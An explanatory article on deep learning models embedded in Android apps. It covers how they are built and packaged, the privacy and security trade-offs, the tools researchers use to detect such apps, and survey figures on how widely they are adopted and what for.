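# Deep learning models inside Android apps: how their use is measured, and what it means for reliability, privacy and security

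## What it means for an app to carry its own model

Many Android apps contain neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. To train a network, a computer repeatedly runs it on examples with known answers, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The result is a model, in practice a file that describes the network's layers and lists its weights. Running the finished model on a new input, such as a photograph, is called inference. It needs far less computation than training, so a phone can often do it.

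An on-device model is a trained network that sits on the phone and runs there, so the input need not go to a server. Apps use such models to retouch photographs, find faces, suggest the next word and recognise speech. Google's *Built on the battle-tested foundation of TensorFlow Lite* reports that more than 100,000 apps run models with the company's software. Large-scale research on these models began in 2018, when Xu, Liu and colleagues took apart the 500 most downloaded free apps in each of 33 categories of Google's app store for *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2019). They could do this because everyone who installs an app receives a copy of its model.

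### One feature, from the server to the phone

Reading a bank card with the phone's camera is a good example because the developers of one card reader published data on it. The user holds the card in front of the phone, and the app fills in the card number and expiry date. The feature is common in payment software. Finix's *Card Scanning Available for iOS and Android* (2026) announced it in July for the payment company's iOS and Android kits, though buyers still type the security code by hand. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (Din, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier readers, Boxer and its successor Daredevil, which ran on about five million devices in 496 apps.

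Models are usually trained on servers, long before release, because training needs more data and computing power than a phone has. For Daredevil, the team began with 1 million card images, some real and some synthetic. The new network had 44% fewer parameters than Boxer's and was less accurate when trained on that data, so they generated another 1.5 million synthetic cards. They tested it on 640 frames from 32 videos of people scanning their cards. The model read the whole card number in 20% of frames when trained on about 495,000 images, and in 56% when trained on 2.5 million. With the larger training set, every number it returned was right. Reading just over half the frames is enough because the camera supplies a stream of them and the app needs only a few good ones.

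The model then has to be converted to a different format. Google's software for this is LiteRT, which converts a model from TensorFlow, PyTorch or JAX, the usual training software, into a single compact .tflite file. LiteRT is the successor to TensorFlow Lite. The paper *LiteRT* (Wang, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) dates the new name to 2024, and most of the research still uses the old one.

Size matters here, because every user must download the file. It comes to roughly the number of parameters times the bytes that each one takes. The largest networks in MobileNet, a family of image models for phones that Howard and Zhu (2017), in *MobileNets*, announced, have 4.24 million parameters. Taking 4.2 million:

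- at 32 bits (4 bytes) each, 4.2 million × 4 = 16.8 million bytes, or 16.8 MB;
- at 8 bits (1 byte) each, 4.2 million × 1 = 4.2 million bytes, or 4.2 MB.

Real files are close to this size. The Android Open Source Project's *mobilenet_v1_1.0_224.tflite* takes up 16,901,128 bytes, and the 8-bit version, *mobilenet_v1_1.0_224_quant.tflite*, takes up 4,276,352. Storing the weights with fewer bits, called quantization, makes them less precise and can change some of the model's answers. Daredevil uses 16 bits for each of its 861,242 parameters, which brings them to 1.65 MB. Smaller models also cost less to deliver. Din and colleagues put the cost of delivering a 5 MB model 50 million times in a month at more than $30,000.

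On the phone, a software library called a framework loads the model file and carries out its arithmetic. Two examples are Google's LiteRT and ncnn, which comes from the Chinese company Tencent. The model is data and the framework is code, and the app needs both. In Google's current instructions for LiteRT, the app's code names the model file and the processor that should run it, which can be the main processor (CPU), the graphics processor (GPU) or a chip for neural networks (NPU). The framework reads the file and prepares it for that processor. The app then sets aside memory for the input and output, copies the input in, starts the run, and reads the resulting numbers.

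Daredevil's network takes a camera frame of 600 by 375 pixels and outputs 51,300 numbers, which ordinary app code has to turn into a card number. The network divides the frame into two grids, one of 38 by 24 cells for small flat digits and one of 19 by 12 for larger embossed ones, making 1,140 cells in all. It proposes three boxes for each cell. Each box has four numbers for its position and eleven scores, one for every digit and one for "no digit here", which makes 45 numbers per cell. The app code discards overlapping boxes, joins the digits together, and applies the Luhn checksum, a rule that genuine card numbers satisfy and most misreadings break. After the first valid reading, the app continues for another 1.5 seconds so that later readings can outvote an early mistake. A fault in any of this code would spoil the result as surely as a bad model would.

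### What sits where in the package

All of it reaches the phone in an APK, the package file for Android apps. An APK is a ZIP archive, so any program that opens ZIP files can open it. The table follows the APK layout in Google's *Reduce your app size* and describes the role each location would have in a card-scanning app.

| Place in the APK | What it holds | In a card-scanning app |
|---|---|---|
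| `classes.dex` | Bytecode: the compiled Java or Kotlin code, in the form that Android's virtual machine reads | The code that opens the camera, calls the framework and checks the digits |
| `lib/` | Native libraries: code for one type of processor, with a subfolder for each type | The framework, usually |
| `assets/` | Files that the app opens by name while it runs | The model file |
| `res/`, `resources.arsc` | Screen layouts, images, texts | The scan button and the frame on the screen |
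| `AndroidManifest.xml` | The app's name, version, access rights and referenced libraries | The request to use the camera |
| `META-INF/` | Signature files | The signature on the package |

The manifest entry is required. Finix's *Card Scanner* warns developers that the operating system will refuse access to the camera without it. The model's location is only a convention. LiteRT's instructions put it in `assets/`, but an app can also download it after installation, which keeps the package small. Google Play limits the compressed download to 200 MB for apps in its current upload format. Google provides a command-line tool that lists the files in an APK and prints any of them.

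### The phone or the server

The same feature could work without a model on the phone. The app would send the picture to a server, which would run the model, and the app would display the answer. Developers do this too, often through ready-made services from Google or Amazon. Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues (2021) found in *Smart at what cost?* that developers tend to put simple off-the-shelf models on the phone and rely on the cloud for larger tasks.

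Google gives five reasons for running models on the phone: there is no round trip to a server, personal data stays on the device, no connection is needed, files are smaller, and power use is lower. I expect the last reason to be the weakest in any app that runs a model continuously, because the phone uses less energy on the radio but more on computation.

The other four apply well to a card scanner. Din and colleagues note that mobile bandwidth varies about a thousandfold between 3G and 5G networks, and that users may pay for the data. A scanner that has to send several frames a second over a slow link works poorly, while one that carries its own model also works offline.

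Running inference on the phone also saves the developer money, because the user's hardware does the computation that the developer would otherwise pay for on a server with every scan. For payment cards, privacy is a stronger reason. Fraudsters get some of their stolen card details from data breaches, and a company that never collects card images has none to lose in a breach. Daredevil does still send a summary of its models' output to a server, which decides whether the card is genuine, and the card number must leave the phone when the user pays. On-device inference therefore reduces what leaves the phone, but the size of the reduction depends on the rest of the app.

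Running a model on the phone also has drawbacks. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, list restrictions on the type and complexity of model, harder scaling, more maintenance, and scarce memory, computing power and energy. A server runs a model at the same speed for every user, but on phones the speed depends on the device. Boxer ran at less than one frame per second on 45% of the Android devices studied, and only 32% of users on those devices got their card read, against 69% on devices that ran at two or more frames per second. Daredevil cut the share of such slow devices to 5% and raised the average success rate on Android from 47% to 88%. Some of that gain may come from a different mix of phones, because Xiaomi devices made up about a quarter of Boxer's Android sample and little more than 1% of Daredevil's. On the slowest phones, Daredevil still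 succeeded only 38% of the time.

Developers can also combine on-device and cloud models. Google's *Gemini Nano* describes a language model that AICore, an Android system service, runs on the phone for apps. If the phone cannot run it, an app can send the request to a larger model in the cloud.

### Who is involved, and who holds the phone

A developer can add a card scanner to an app without training a model. Companies such as Face++ and SenseTime sell software development kits (SDKs), bundles of code that a developer adds to an app, with the models already inside. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes the buyer as getting a licence and a black box. An SDK can also depend on another company's models. Finix's kit reads cards with text recognition from ML Kit, Google's set of ready-made machine-learning functions, so a shop that installs the kit relies on two other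 companies for a feature that its customers take to be its own. The shop is still responsible for the kit, because Google's store rules make developers answer for third-party code in their apps. Google's advice on SDKs extends this to data that a kit collects, even for functions the app never uses.

The phone maker decides which chip the model will run on. Din and colleagues count more than 2,000 chip designs in use on Android, too many for a developer to optimise for each. Partly for that reason, they ran their Android models on the CPU. The user owns the phone, supplies the input, and grants or refuses access to the camera.

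Because of that ownership, the developer does not control the machine on which the model runs. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* (2019) sets out a principle of multi-party consent, which gives the developer a say. Even the party that mainly controls a piece of data may act on it only if the other parties involved agree. But the principle holds only on a phone whose system software enforces it. An attacker can install the app on their own phone, unpack the APK, and modify the system to watch the app's memory while it runs. Sun and colleagues assumed an attacker of this kind, knowledgeable but without exceptional skill. A company that keeps its model on a server can limit the number of queries, quickly replace the model, or close an account, but it can do little about a copy on someone else's phone.

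In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for on-device AI, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish attackers who control only the input, attackers who can get at the model file, and attackers who can observe the app as it runs. They consider access to the file the most realistic assumption in many cases, since the file ships to every user. Observing a running app is practical on the attacker's own phone and much harder on somebody else's. They consider control of the input a strong assumption, because the user normally decides what the camera sees.

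That last judgement fails for the card scanner, Daredevil. It is meant to catch people who have stolen a card's number but do not have the card, so the user is the suspect and chooses what to show the camera. The user can also tamper with the app, the video stream or the models. Din and colleagues acknowledge this. They use a Google service to check the integrity of the phone's software, describe the contest with attackers as an arms race, and accept the exposure in order to keep card images on the phone.

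Putting a model on a phone can lead to three kinds of harm: wrong results, exposed data, and a copied or altered model. Wrong results can occur without an attacker. A slow phone may fail to read a valid card and lock its owner out of a payment, and Daredevil's makers found one brand of card whose tiny digits their model could not read without a zoomed-in second pass. Data is exposed when an app or a kit handles images and text on the phone and then passes them on, even if the user believed the processing was local. A rival can copy the model, or an attacker can alter it and put it back into a doctored version of the app. Sun and colleagues found bank-card readers among the models they extracted from real apps. They also point out that a stolen model makes it easier to cause wrong results on purpose, because whoever holds it can search in private for inputs that fool it.

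## Finding the apps that use deep learning

App stores do not label apps that contain a neural network, so a study of on-device models has to begin by finding them. The researcher must decide which apps to collect and what evidence inside a package counts as a sign of deep learning. Both decisions affect every later figure. Even with a perfect detector, a survey of popular photo apps would report a very different share of apps that use deep learning than a survey of a whole store. Existing detectors also miss many of these apps.

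### Choosing the sample

Most surveys take their apps directly from a store, as Xu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Almeida and colleagues did. Others use AndroZoo, a research archive of millions of Android packages from Google Play and other stores. Li, Dang and colleagues searched more than seven million of its apps for *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, and Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) drew a small sample from it for *LLMAID*.

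| Survey | Detection tool | Apps examined | Source of the apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | DL Sniffer | 16,500 | Google Play: top 500 free apps in each of 33 categories, June and September 2018 |
| Sun and colleagues | ModelXRay | 46,753 | Google Play (12,711 "trending" and "new" apps) and two Chinese stores (34,042 recently updated apps) |
| Almeida and colleagues | gaugeNN | 16,653 | Google Play: up to 500 top free apps per category, April 2021, with an earlier snapshot from February 2020 |
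| Li and colleagues | AI Discriminator | 7,259,232 | AndroZoo |
| Liu and colleagues | LLMAID | 3,819 | AndroZoo: apps still on Google Play whose descriptions point to AI, from five recent years |

A list of the most downloaded apps suits a study of what people have on their phones, because a small number of apps account for most downloads, but it doesn't represent the store as a whole. Almeida and colleagues describe their sample as the top 0.6% of the apps on Google Play. Xu and colleagues found deep learning concentrated among the most popular apps, so the share of AI apps on such a list probably overstates the share in the store. gaugeNN gets its list by imitating the requests that the store app on a Samsung S10 with a British account would send, and requests from a different phone or country might return other apps. Both teams left out paid apps.

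Xu and colleagues compared two snapshots of apps, taken three months apart, to see how many apps had added or dropped deep learning. Because the list of apps had changed between snapshots, they counted only the changes in the 11,710 apps that appeared in both.

Sun and colleagues wanted to study both American and Chinese apps, but 31,850 apps, more than two thirds of their sample, came from one Chinese store, 360 Mobile Assistant. Overall percentages from their study therefore mostly reflect the apps in that store.

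Sampling from the AndroZoo archive removes the bias towards popular apps but brings in many old ones. Liu and colleagues counted 23,321,823 apps in the archive and found only 2,298,423 of them still on Google Play. Li and colleagues' apps go back to 2010, whereas Google, Facebook, Tencent and Baidu all released their deep learning frameworks for phones in 2017. The share of AI apps in the archive is therefore an average that includes years when hardly any developer could have shipped a model.

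### Fingerprints of known frameworks

A neural network's compiled code is mostly multiplication and addition, as is much of the code in a game or a video player, so it is hard to recognise directly. Xu and colleagues instead looked for the frameworks that run the models, reasoning that most developers will use an existing framework because writing one takes great effort.

DL Sniffer detects 16 deep learning frameworks in Android apps. It unpacks the APK, extracts the native libraries (`.so` files), and searches each library's read-only data section, where a compiler puts fixed text such as function names and error messages. Libraries that contain TensorFlow, for example, always have the string `TF_AllocateTensor` there. Some frameworks offer only a Java interface and leave no native library. For these, DL Sniffer converts the app's bytecode into a readable form and searches the names of classes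 and methods. Almost every app that includes DeepLearning4J contains a class named `MultiLayerConfiguration`.

A search for 16 known frameworks misses engines that developers wrote themselves, so DL Sniffer also searches the libraries for general terms such as "convolution" and "lstm" (a type of network for sequences). Because these terms also appear for other reasons, Xu and colleagues reverse-engineered the matching apps and removed the false positives. They also checked the framework matches by hand. Of the 211 apps left in September 2018, 34 (16%) used engines written by their own developers, which a search for known frameworks alone would have missed. Both searches would miss such an engine if it contained none of the general terms.

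The manual check is what makes these results trustworthy, and it also limits the method to samples with a few hundred hits.

gaugeNN reuses this library search and adds a test of its own for model files. It compares file names with 69 known formats, many of them as unspecific as `.json` or `.bin`, and then looks inside each candidate for a marker that the format requires. A TensorFlow Lite file, for instance, has the characters "TFL3" at a set position. The two tests gave different counts for April 2021. Almeida and colleagues found framework libraries in 377 apps and readable model files in 342. They attribute the gap of 35 apps to models that the developer encrypted or disguised, or that the app downloads later. A survey that counts libraries and one that counts models will thus disagree by about a tenth on the same apps.

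gaugeNN also searches the bytecode for calls to Google's and Amazon's cloud AI services, and keeps these apps in a separate count. Developers who send data to a server of their own do not show up in it.

### Keyword dictionaries

Sun and colleagues turned the fingerprints into a dictionary that anyone can extend. Their tool, ModelXRay, searches native libraries for short keywords such as `mxnet`, `ncnn` and `st_mobile` (SenseTime's kit), and for generic ones such as `cnn` and `rnn`. To reduce false hits, it also looks for likely model files, ignoring files that are under 8 KB or have an ending such as `.jpg`.

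Sun and colleagues tested ModelXRay on 438 apps, half of which used machine learning. It raised no false alarms but missed 30 apps, all of which used less common frameworks whose keywords were not in the dictionary. The paper reports a false negative rate of 6.8%, which divides the 30 misses by all 438 apps. The correct rate divides them by the 219 apps that used machine learning, which gives 13.7%. In a separate check, they drew 100 apps at random from those that ModelXRay had flagged in the full sample and found that three had no machine learning.

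Li and colleagues built the largest dictionary, for a tool that had to run on millions of apps without manual checks. They started with the keywords used by Xu and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, then added package names and file endings from each framework's source code and documentation. They deleted terms that also occur in ordinary software, tested the dictionary on a small set of apps, and deleted any terms that still caused false matches. The tool, AI Discriminator, unpacks an app and searches all its files. A single match is enough to mark the app as using a framework. For example, the string `org.tensorflow.lite` marks it as using TensorFlow Lite. Many apps use the OpenCV library only for plain image processing, so the tool counts OpenCV only if the app contains its machine-learning part, `org.opencv.ml`.

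The dictionary also includes toolkits for methods older than deep learning, such as decision trees, and cloud services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Baidu. An "AI app" in this study may therefore have no neural network on the phone.

Li and colleagues checked the tool on 450 apps that they had labelled by hand, 225 with AI and 225 without. It flagged 188 of the AI apps and none of the others. Two measures describe this result:

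- precision, the share of flagged apps that really use AI: 188/188 = 100%;
- recall, the share of apps using AI that the tool flags: 188/225 = 83.6%.

Most of the 37 misses result from excluding ambiguous keywords to achieve perfect precision. For example, files ending in `.prototxt` often describe a neural network, but other programs use the same ending for configuration files. Li and colleagues therefore dropped the keyword and missed the AI apps that only it would have caught.

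The lack of false positives among the 225 ordinary apps is weaker evidence of the list's accuracy than it looks, because AI apps are so rare in the archive. AI Discriminator flagged 56,682 of 7,259,232 apps, or 0.8%. If nearly all of those were mistakes, the tool would be wrong about 0.8% of ordinary apps, and a test on 225 of them would still find no mistakes about one time in six. Judging the list requires checking apps drawn from it, which Liu and colleagues later did.

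### Language models that interpret names

A dictionary contains only the names its makers knew. Liu and colleagues wanted a tool that could assess unfamiliar names, so they replaced the dictionary with a language model. Their tool, LLMAID, works in four stages.

1. *Candidate extraction.* The program lists the app's packages, the functions it calls, its asset files and the web addresses in its code. The addresses matter because an app that contacts `api.openai.com` uses AI without carrying a model.
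2. *Knowledge base interaction.* It removes the standard Java and Android names and looks up the rest in two stores of earlier verdicts, one for AI components and one for everything else.
3. *Capability analysis and detection.* Names without a stored verdict go to the language model, three at a time, along with five worked examples. The model first describes what each component does and then decides whether that is AI.
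4. *Service summarization.* The language model turns the AI components into a short account of what the app uses AI for.

In the third stage, the language model identified `com.google.mlkit.vision.objects` as Google's kit for finding and tracking objects in pictures, which a good dictionary would also catch. It also identified `nlp.WordPieceModelPB` as a component that splits text into pieces for a language model, a name few people would think to put in a dictionary. After the standard names were removed, the median app still had about 434 packages and 296 functions to judge, and the language model classed about 10 of the packages and 33 of the functions as AI.

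On the same 382 apps, asking for a description before the verdict took 639 seconds per app and found 2,859 AI components, while asking for the verdict first took 227 seconds and found 2,192. The number of apps with at least one AI component hardly changed (378 against 371). Li and colleagues ran AI Discriminator on 96 parallel threads for about two months, or roughly 70 seconds of one thread's time per app. At 639 seconds each, their seven million apps would take 96 threads about a year and a half. The machines differ, and stored verdicts should speed up a long run, but the running time is still a reason to keep using keywords.

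Those 382 apps were drawn at random from AI Discriminator's 56,682. Two of the researchers labelled all 49,371 components in them by hand, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Measured against their labels, LLMAID had a precision of 98% and a recall of 93% in identifying AI components. The test gives little indication of how many AI apps LLMAID would miss, because every app in it had already matched a keyword. It does support AI Discriminator's precision. LLMAID found AI components in 378 of the 382 apps, and the other four contained no sign of AI except files ending in `.model`. So probably about 99% of the apps that the keyword list flags do contain AI, which the clean result on 225 ordinary apps could not establish.

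Liu and colleagues then ran both tools on the 3,819 apps of their own sample. AI Discriminator flagged 603 and LLMAID 1,366. The paper describes this in one place as "242% more" and in another as more than twice as many, and only the second fits its tables:

- 1,366 / 603 = 2.27, so LLMAID flagged 127% more apps;
- 242% more would have meant 603 × 3.42, or about 2,060 apps.

Both tools flagged 546 apps, which should leave 603 − 546 = 57 that only the keywords caught, but the paper lists nine, so this count is also inconsistent, with 48 apps unaccounted for. Liu and colleagues inspected the nine and rejected them all. Seven had matched only because a data file mentioned a term such as "DecisionTreeClassifier". The other two each contained a single `.tflite` file, which they considered too little evidence. Rejecting those two is debatable in a survey of on-device models, since a `.tflite` file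 is normally a neural network.

Liu and colleagues decompiled a random 86 of the 820 apps that only LLMAID flagged and confirmed AI in 83. At that rate, about 790 of the 820 use AI. Adding the 546 apps that both tools flagged gives about 1,340 AI apps in the sample. AI Discriminator found 546 of these, a recall of 41%. Even if it had correctly identified all 48 missing apps, its recall would be only 43%, about half the 84% in its own test.

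Part of that drop comes from a real weakness of keywords. Some of the newly found apps call OpenAI's service from Java code or native libraries, and AI Discriminator had no rule for that. Another part comes from LLMAID's looser definition of AI, which includes operations on tensors (the arrays of numbers that networks work on) and the parsing of input data. LLMAID puts these under the heading of data analysis, which was the main category for 643 of its 1,366 apps. Only 644 of the 11,081 AI components in those apps were model files, so few of the finds bear directly on models stored on the phone.

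### Correcting a count for missed apps

A detector with known precision and recall allows a simple correction. The number of flagged apps times the precision gives the true finds, and dividing by the recall adds the missed ones. For AI Discriminator, with Li and colleagues' own figures:

56,682 × 1 / (188/225) = 56,682 × 225/188 ≈ 67,800

On this estimate, the tool missed about 11,200 AI apps in the archive. With 225 apps in the test, sampling error alone puts the recall between about 79% and 88%, and the corrected count between about 64,000 and 72,000. If 3% of the flagged apps were false positives, as in Sun and colleagues' check of ModelXRay, the estimate would fall only slightly, to 65,800.

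A larger problem is that Li and colleagues took their test apps from the studies of Xu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, who had found AI apps largely by searching for keywords. AI Discriminator's dictionary began with those same keywords, so the recall of 84% holds only for the kind of app that keyword searches find. An app that all three tools miss had little chance of entering the test, so the true recall is probably lower and the true count higher. Using the 41% from Liu and colleagues' sample instead would give about 139,000 apps. That figure is no more reliable, because their sample consists of recent apps that advertise AI, while most apps in the archive are older and not about AI. Both counts also include apps that use cloud services or classical machine learning, so neither is an estimate of how many apps contain a neural network.

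A sound estimate would require checking by hand a random sample of the apps that the tool did not flag. Nobody has done this, presumably because it would take a lot of work to find even a few missed apps. If 11,200 of the 7.2 million unflagged apps use AI, that is about one in 650, so a researcher who took apart 1,000 packages could expect to find one or two.

### Where detection goes wrong

All these tools check whether an app contains a component, but an app can contain a framework without using it. A developer may remove a feature and leave its library behind, or add a software kit for one function that also brings in a framework for another. Xu and colleagues name this as a limit of DL Sniffer, and even after manual checks they could not confirm what 10 of their 211 apps used deep learning for. Almeida and colleagues did not examine whether apps ever call the models they ship. *LLMs in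 Mobile Apps* (2025) has a stricter definition, under which an app must both contain a large language model component and use it to provide a function.

That definition is hard to apply at scale. An analyst can check whether any path in the code leads from the app's own functions to the framework, which Xu and colleagues planned as an improvement. The analyst can also run the app, but must then find the deep learning feature and trigger it, which Sun and colleagues considered impractical for tens of thousands of apps.

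Unused libraries also make it harder to count models that arrive after installation. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps with a machine-learning library but no model file, and concluded that these apps must download their models when they run. Some surely do, but an app with an unused library would look the same, and so would one whose model has a name that ModelXRay does not recognise. Analysts can miss other apps entirely, because Google's App Bundle format lets developers deliver parts of an app on demand. If both the framework and the model arrive this way, an analyst who has only the basic package sees neither. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one reason why some apps that advertise advanced AI contained no trace of it.

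Many developers obfuscate their apps with a tool that replaces the names in their Java code with meaningless letters, so an informative package name becomes something like `d.f.e.x`. Neither a dictionary nor a language model can infer much from such a name. In the AI apps that Liu and colleagues measured, the median share of obfuscated names was 12% for files and 20% for folders, and the two deobfuscation tools they tried failed or gave poor results. The true shares may be higher, because the apps came from AI Discriminator's list, which is less likely to include heavily obfuscated apps. Text inside native libraries is a more reliable clue, because tools that rename Java classes don't change compiled C++ code.

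Dictionaries also go out of date. Huang and colleagues' list of current model formats for phones includes `.pte`, which ExecuTorch uses to run PyTorch models. This format is missing from gaugeNN's 69 formats and from the PyTorch endings that Li and colleagues give, `.pt` and `.ptl`. Anyone who reuses an old dictionary needs to add such formats and test whether apps built with LiteRT still contain the strings that identified TensorFlow Lite. Apps that use Gemini Nano through Android's AICore service are harder still to find, because the model belongs to the system and the app's package need not contain a model or a framework.

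A language model goes out of date more slowly than a list, but it can give a plausible, made-up function for a name, or answer the same question differently at different times. Liu and colleagues reduced this variation by lowering the setting that controls randomness, and they chose GPT-3.5-turbo because it was cheap. The method would work with any newer model, but the new model's answers would need to be checked against hand labels again.

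The way Liu and colleagues chose their apps limits what their counts can show. They searched app descriptions for terms such as "deep learning" and "facial recognition", then had ChatGPT judge from each description whether the app was likely to use AI. This gave them 15,517 apps, from which they drew the 3,819. A shop whose app reads bank cards with the camera has no reason to mention AI in its description, so the search would miss it. The 36% of apps in which LLMAID found AI is therefore not an estimate of the share across Google Play. The figure is surprisingly low for apps that had all passed a filter for AI claims, and it is unclear how many of the others run their AI on a server, download it later, or only advertise it.

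## How many apps use deep learning, and for what

In June 2026 about one app in ninety on Google Play contained TensorFlow Lite, and these apps accounted for 13% of all installs. The figures come from AppBrain's *Android Development Tool statistics and market share* (2026), which reports the software libraries that the app-analytics company finds in the store's apps. They cover only one framework, and AppBrain warns that an app can contain a library that its developer doesn't use. Nobody has published a recent count of all the apps on Google Play that use deep learning. The closest is the search of the AndroZoo archive by Li and colleagues, whose yearly figures stop at 2021.

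An estimate for today therefore has to draw on surveys that looked at different apps and counted different things. The table compares them. Two of the counts come from *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which studied iPhone apps but also searched a large set of Android apps.

| Survey | Date of the apps | Apps examined | What counted as a find | Apps found | Share |
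|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | June 2018 | 16,500 top free apps, Google Play | A deep learning framework or home-made engine, confirmed by hand | 166 | 1.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | September 2018 | 16,500 top free apps, Google Play | As above | 211 | 1.3% |
| Almeida and colleagues | February 2020 | About 16,500 top free apps, Google Play | A deep learning framework | 236 | About 1.4% |
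| Almeida and colleagues | April 2021 | 16,653 top free apps, Google Play | As above | 377 | 2.3% |
| Li and colleagues | 2010 onwards | 7,259,232 apps, AndroZoo | Any AI keyword, including cloud services and older methods | 56,682 | 0.78% |
| Hu and colleagues | 2022 or earlier | 26,346 apps, Google Play | A model on the phone | 423 | 1.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | September 2022 | 2,312 top free iPhone apps | A model file that ran on test input | 190 | 8.2% |
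| Liu and colleagues | 2019 to 2023 | 3,819 Google Play apps that advertise AI | Any AI component | 1,366 | 35.8% |
| AppBrain | June 2026 | All apps on Google Play | TensorFlow Lite code | Not given | 1.12% |

The 35.8% is so high because Liu and colleagues started from apps whose descriptions mentioned AI. The other shares also go up and down. Most of the difference between 2.3% in 2021 and 1.12% in 2026 comes from the choice of apps, so it doesn't show that developers lost interest.

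### Why a smaller share can go with wider use

Popular apps adopted deep learning first. In September 2018, the median app with deep learning had 5,000,000 downloads, compared with 100,000 for the median app without it. The 211 apps that Xu and colleagues found made up 1.3% of their sample but 11.9% of its downloads. They attribute this to the resources needed to collect data and to train and test a model, which small companies and lone developers often lack.

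The effect is strong enough to change the result within a single survey. Half of the 211 apps that used deep learning ranked in the top 89 of their category. Those places hold 2,937 apps across 33 categories, so a survey that stopped at rank 89 would have found deep learning in about 106 of them, or 3.6%. Among the other 13,563 apps, the share was about 0.8%.

Extending the list to the whole store lowers the share again. Google Play held at least 1.8 million apps in early 2026, the number that researchers at the security news site Cybernews examined for a scan described in TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data*. Suppose that 10% of the 16,500 most popular apps now carry a model, more than four times the share in 2021, and that 1% of the rest do:

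- popular apps: 16,500 × 10% = 1,650;
- all other apps: 1,783,500 × 1% = 17,835;
- share of the whole store: 19,485 / 1,800,000 = 1.08%.

These inputs are invented, but the result is close to AppBrain's 1.12%, so that figure is compatible with a large rise in deep learning among the apps most people have on their phones. The share of installs is a better guide to use. By AppBrain's figures, the average app with TensorFlow Lite has about twelve times as many installs as the average app in the store.

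Old, abandoned apps also seem to account for much of the gap between the 0.78% figure from AndroZoo and the higher shares in the store surveys. Li and colleagues give the number of AI apps in each store category and their share of that category, so the size of each category can be calculated. Finance, for instance, has 2,845 AI apps, which make up 7.28% of the category, so it contains about 39,000 apps. Together, the categories contain about 1.17 million apps, of which 21,639, or 1.8%, use AI. This is more than twice the share in the whole archive. The team collected the categories from app stores, so the breakdown presumably leaves out apps that had disappeared by then.

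### Growth since 2018

The clearest evidence of growth comes from Xu and colleagues, who repeated their count after three months using the same method and found 27% more apps with deep learning. Some of that rise could have come from changes in the list of popular apps, but among the 11,710 apps on both lists, the number using deep learning also rose by 29%, from 147 to 190. Of these apps, 48 had added deep learning and 5 had dropped it.

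Between February 2020 and April 2021, the number of apps that Almeida and colleagues found using deep learning rose by 60%, from 236 to 377, and the number of model files they could read doubled, from 821 to 1,666. Combined with the earlier figures from Xu and colleagues, these counts don't show adoption accelerating, although Almeida and colleagues describe it that way. The count rose by 15 apps a month in the summer of 2018, by about 1.5 a month over the next 17 months, and by ten a month after that. The slowdown more likely comes from the change of tool than from a real drop in adoption. The 211 apps counted in September 2018 include 34 with home-made engines, and an automatic search may well find fewer of these.

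In AndroZoo, which covers a longer period, the share of AI apps among each year's releases rose slowly until 2018 and then steeply until 2021. However, the yearly counts on the chart by Li and colleagues add up to only 6,878 apps, so the chart omits most of the 56,682 apps on their list.

The evidence for later years covers only TensorFlow Lite. *TensorFlow Lite*, an undated page by another app-analytics company, 42matters, lists 366 Android apps that added the framework in one month and 295 that removed it. In 2018, nearly ten apps had taken up deep learning for each one that dropped it. If TensorFlow Lite is in 1.12% of 1.8 million apps, or about 20,000, the net gain of 71 apps is less than half a percent for the month. That suggests slow growth, though a single undated month is weak evidence.

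An app that removes the framework may still keep its model, because Google offers the same software through Google Play services, which it keeps up to date on Android phones. An app that uses this shared copy can be up to 8 MB smaller. The Android Developers Blog (2022) named this version Android's official engine for running models and reported that tens of thousands of apps already used it. A scan that looks for the framework inside each package could miss those apps.

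This may partly explain why Google's own total, more than 100,000 apps, is five times the estimate of 20,000. Google's software also runs on iPhones and in apps from other stores, and the company does not explain how it counts. The number of Android apps that run models with Google's software could lie anywhere between the two figures.

### What the apps use it for

In 2018 the most common use of deep learning was photo beautification, in 97 of the 211 apps, followed by face detection, in 52. Xu and colleagues used each app's description and contents to work out what it did with deep learning. They found 149 apps that applied it to images, 26 to text and 24 to sound, with some apps in more than one group. The photography category contained 61 of the apps. Keyboards accounted for much of the text group, with word and emoji prediction in 15 apps and automatic correction in 10.

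The team also judged whether deep learning was a core feature of each app. It counted as core if users were likely to trigger it every time they opened the app, and if the app's main function would suffer badly or fail without it. Text recognition is core to Adobe Scan, which turns pictures of documents into text, but not to the payment app Alipay, which uses it only to read identity cards. Deep learning was core in 171 of the 211 apps (81%), and in 85% of the apps where the team could identify what it was used for. It was core in 94 of the 97 photo beautification apps, but in only 7 of the 18 apps with speech recognition and 2 of the 11 with recommendations.

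By 2021, communication and finance apps had the most models, ahead of photography apps, which had led a year earlier. Almeida and colleagues link the change to the pandemic, when people relied more on messaging and banks had to check identities remotely. Many of the finance models detect bank cards or identity documents. Health and medical apps also gained models, while lifestyle, food and smartwatch apps lost some. The team also found models that recognise wine bottles, monitor babies, track the movement of horses and detect car crashes for insurers.

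They identified the tasks of 1,531 models from their names, layers and the shape of their inputs and outputs. Of these, 1,495 work on images, including 788 that detect objects, 197 that detect faces, 192 that trace contours and 185 that read text. Only 17 handle language and 15 handle sound. Only eight are for photo beautification, which seems to contradict the 2018 survey, probably because the survey counted apps rather than models. A retouching app may use one model to find the face and another to trace its outline, and these would be counted here as face and contour detection. The 788 object detectors include many copies of the same few models, so they don't represent 788 separate decisions by developers.

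Li and colleagues counted apps by store category, and finance comes first by a wide margin. The table shows seven of the categories:

| Category | AI apps | Share of the category | Average installs per AI app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 2,845 | 7.28% | 143,337 |
| Photography | 807 | 4.75% | 1,639,865 |
| Productivity | 1,752 | 3.80% | 2,969,649 |
| Food and drink | 1,322 | 3.27% | 53,698 |
| Communication | 512 | 2.34% | 2,011,779 |
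| Education | 1,920 | 1.30% | 20,266 |
| Puzzle games | 61 | 0.21% | 97,574 |

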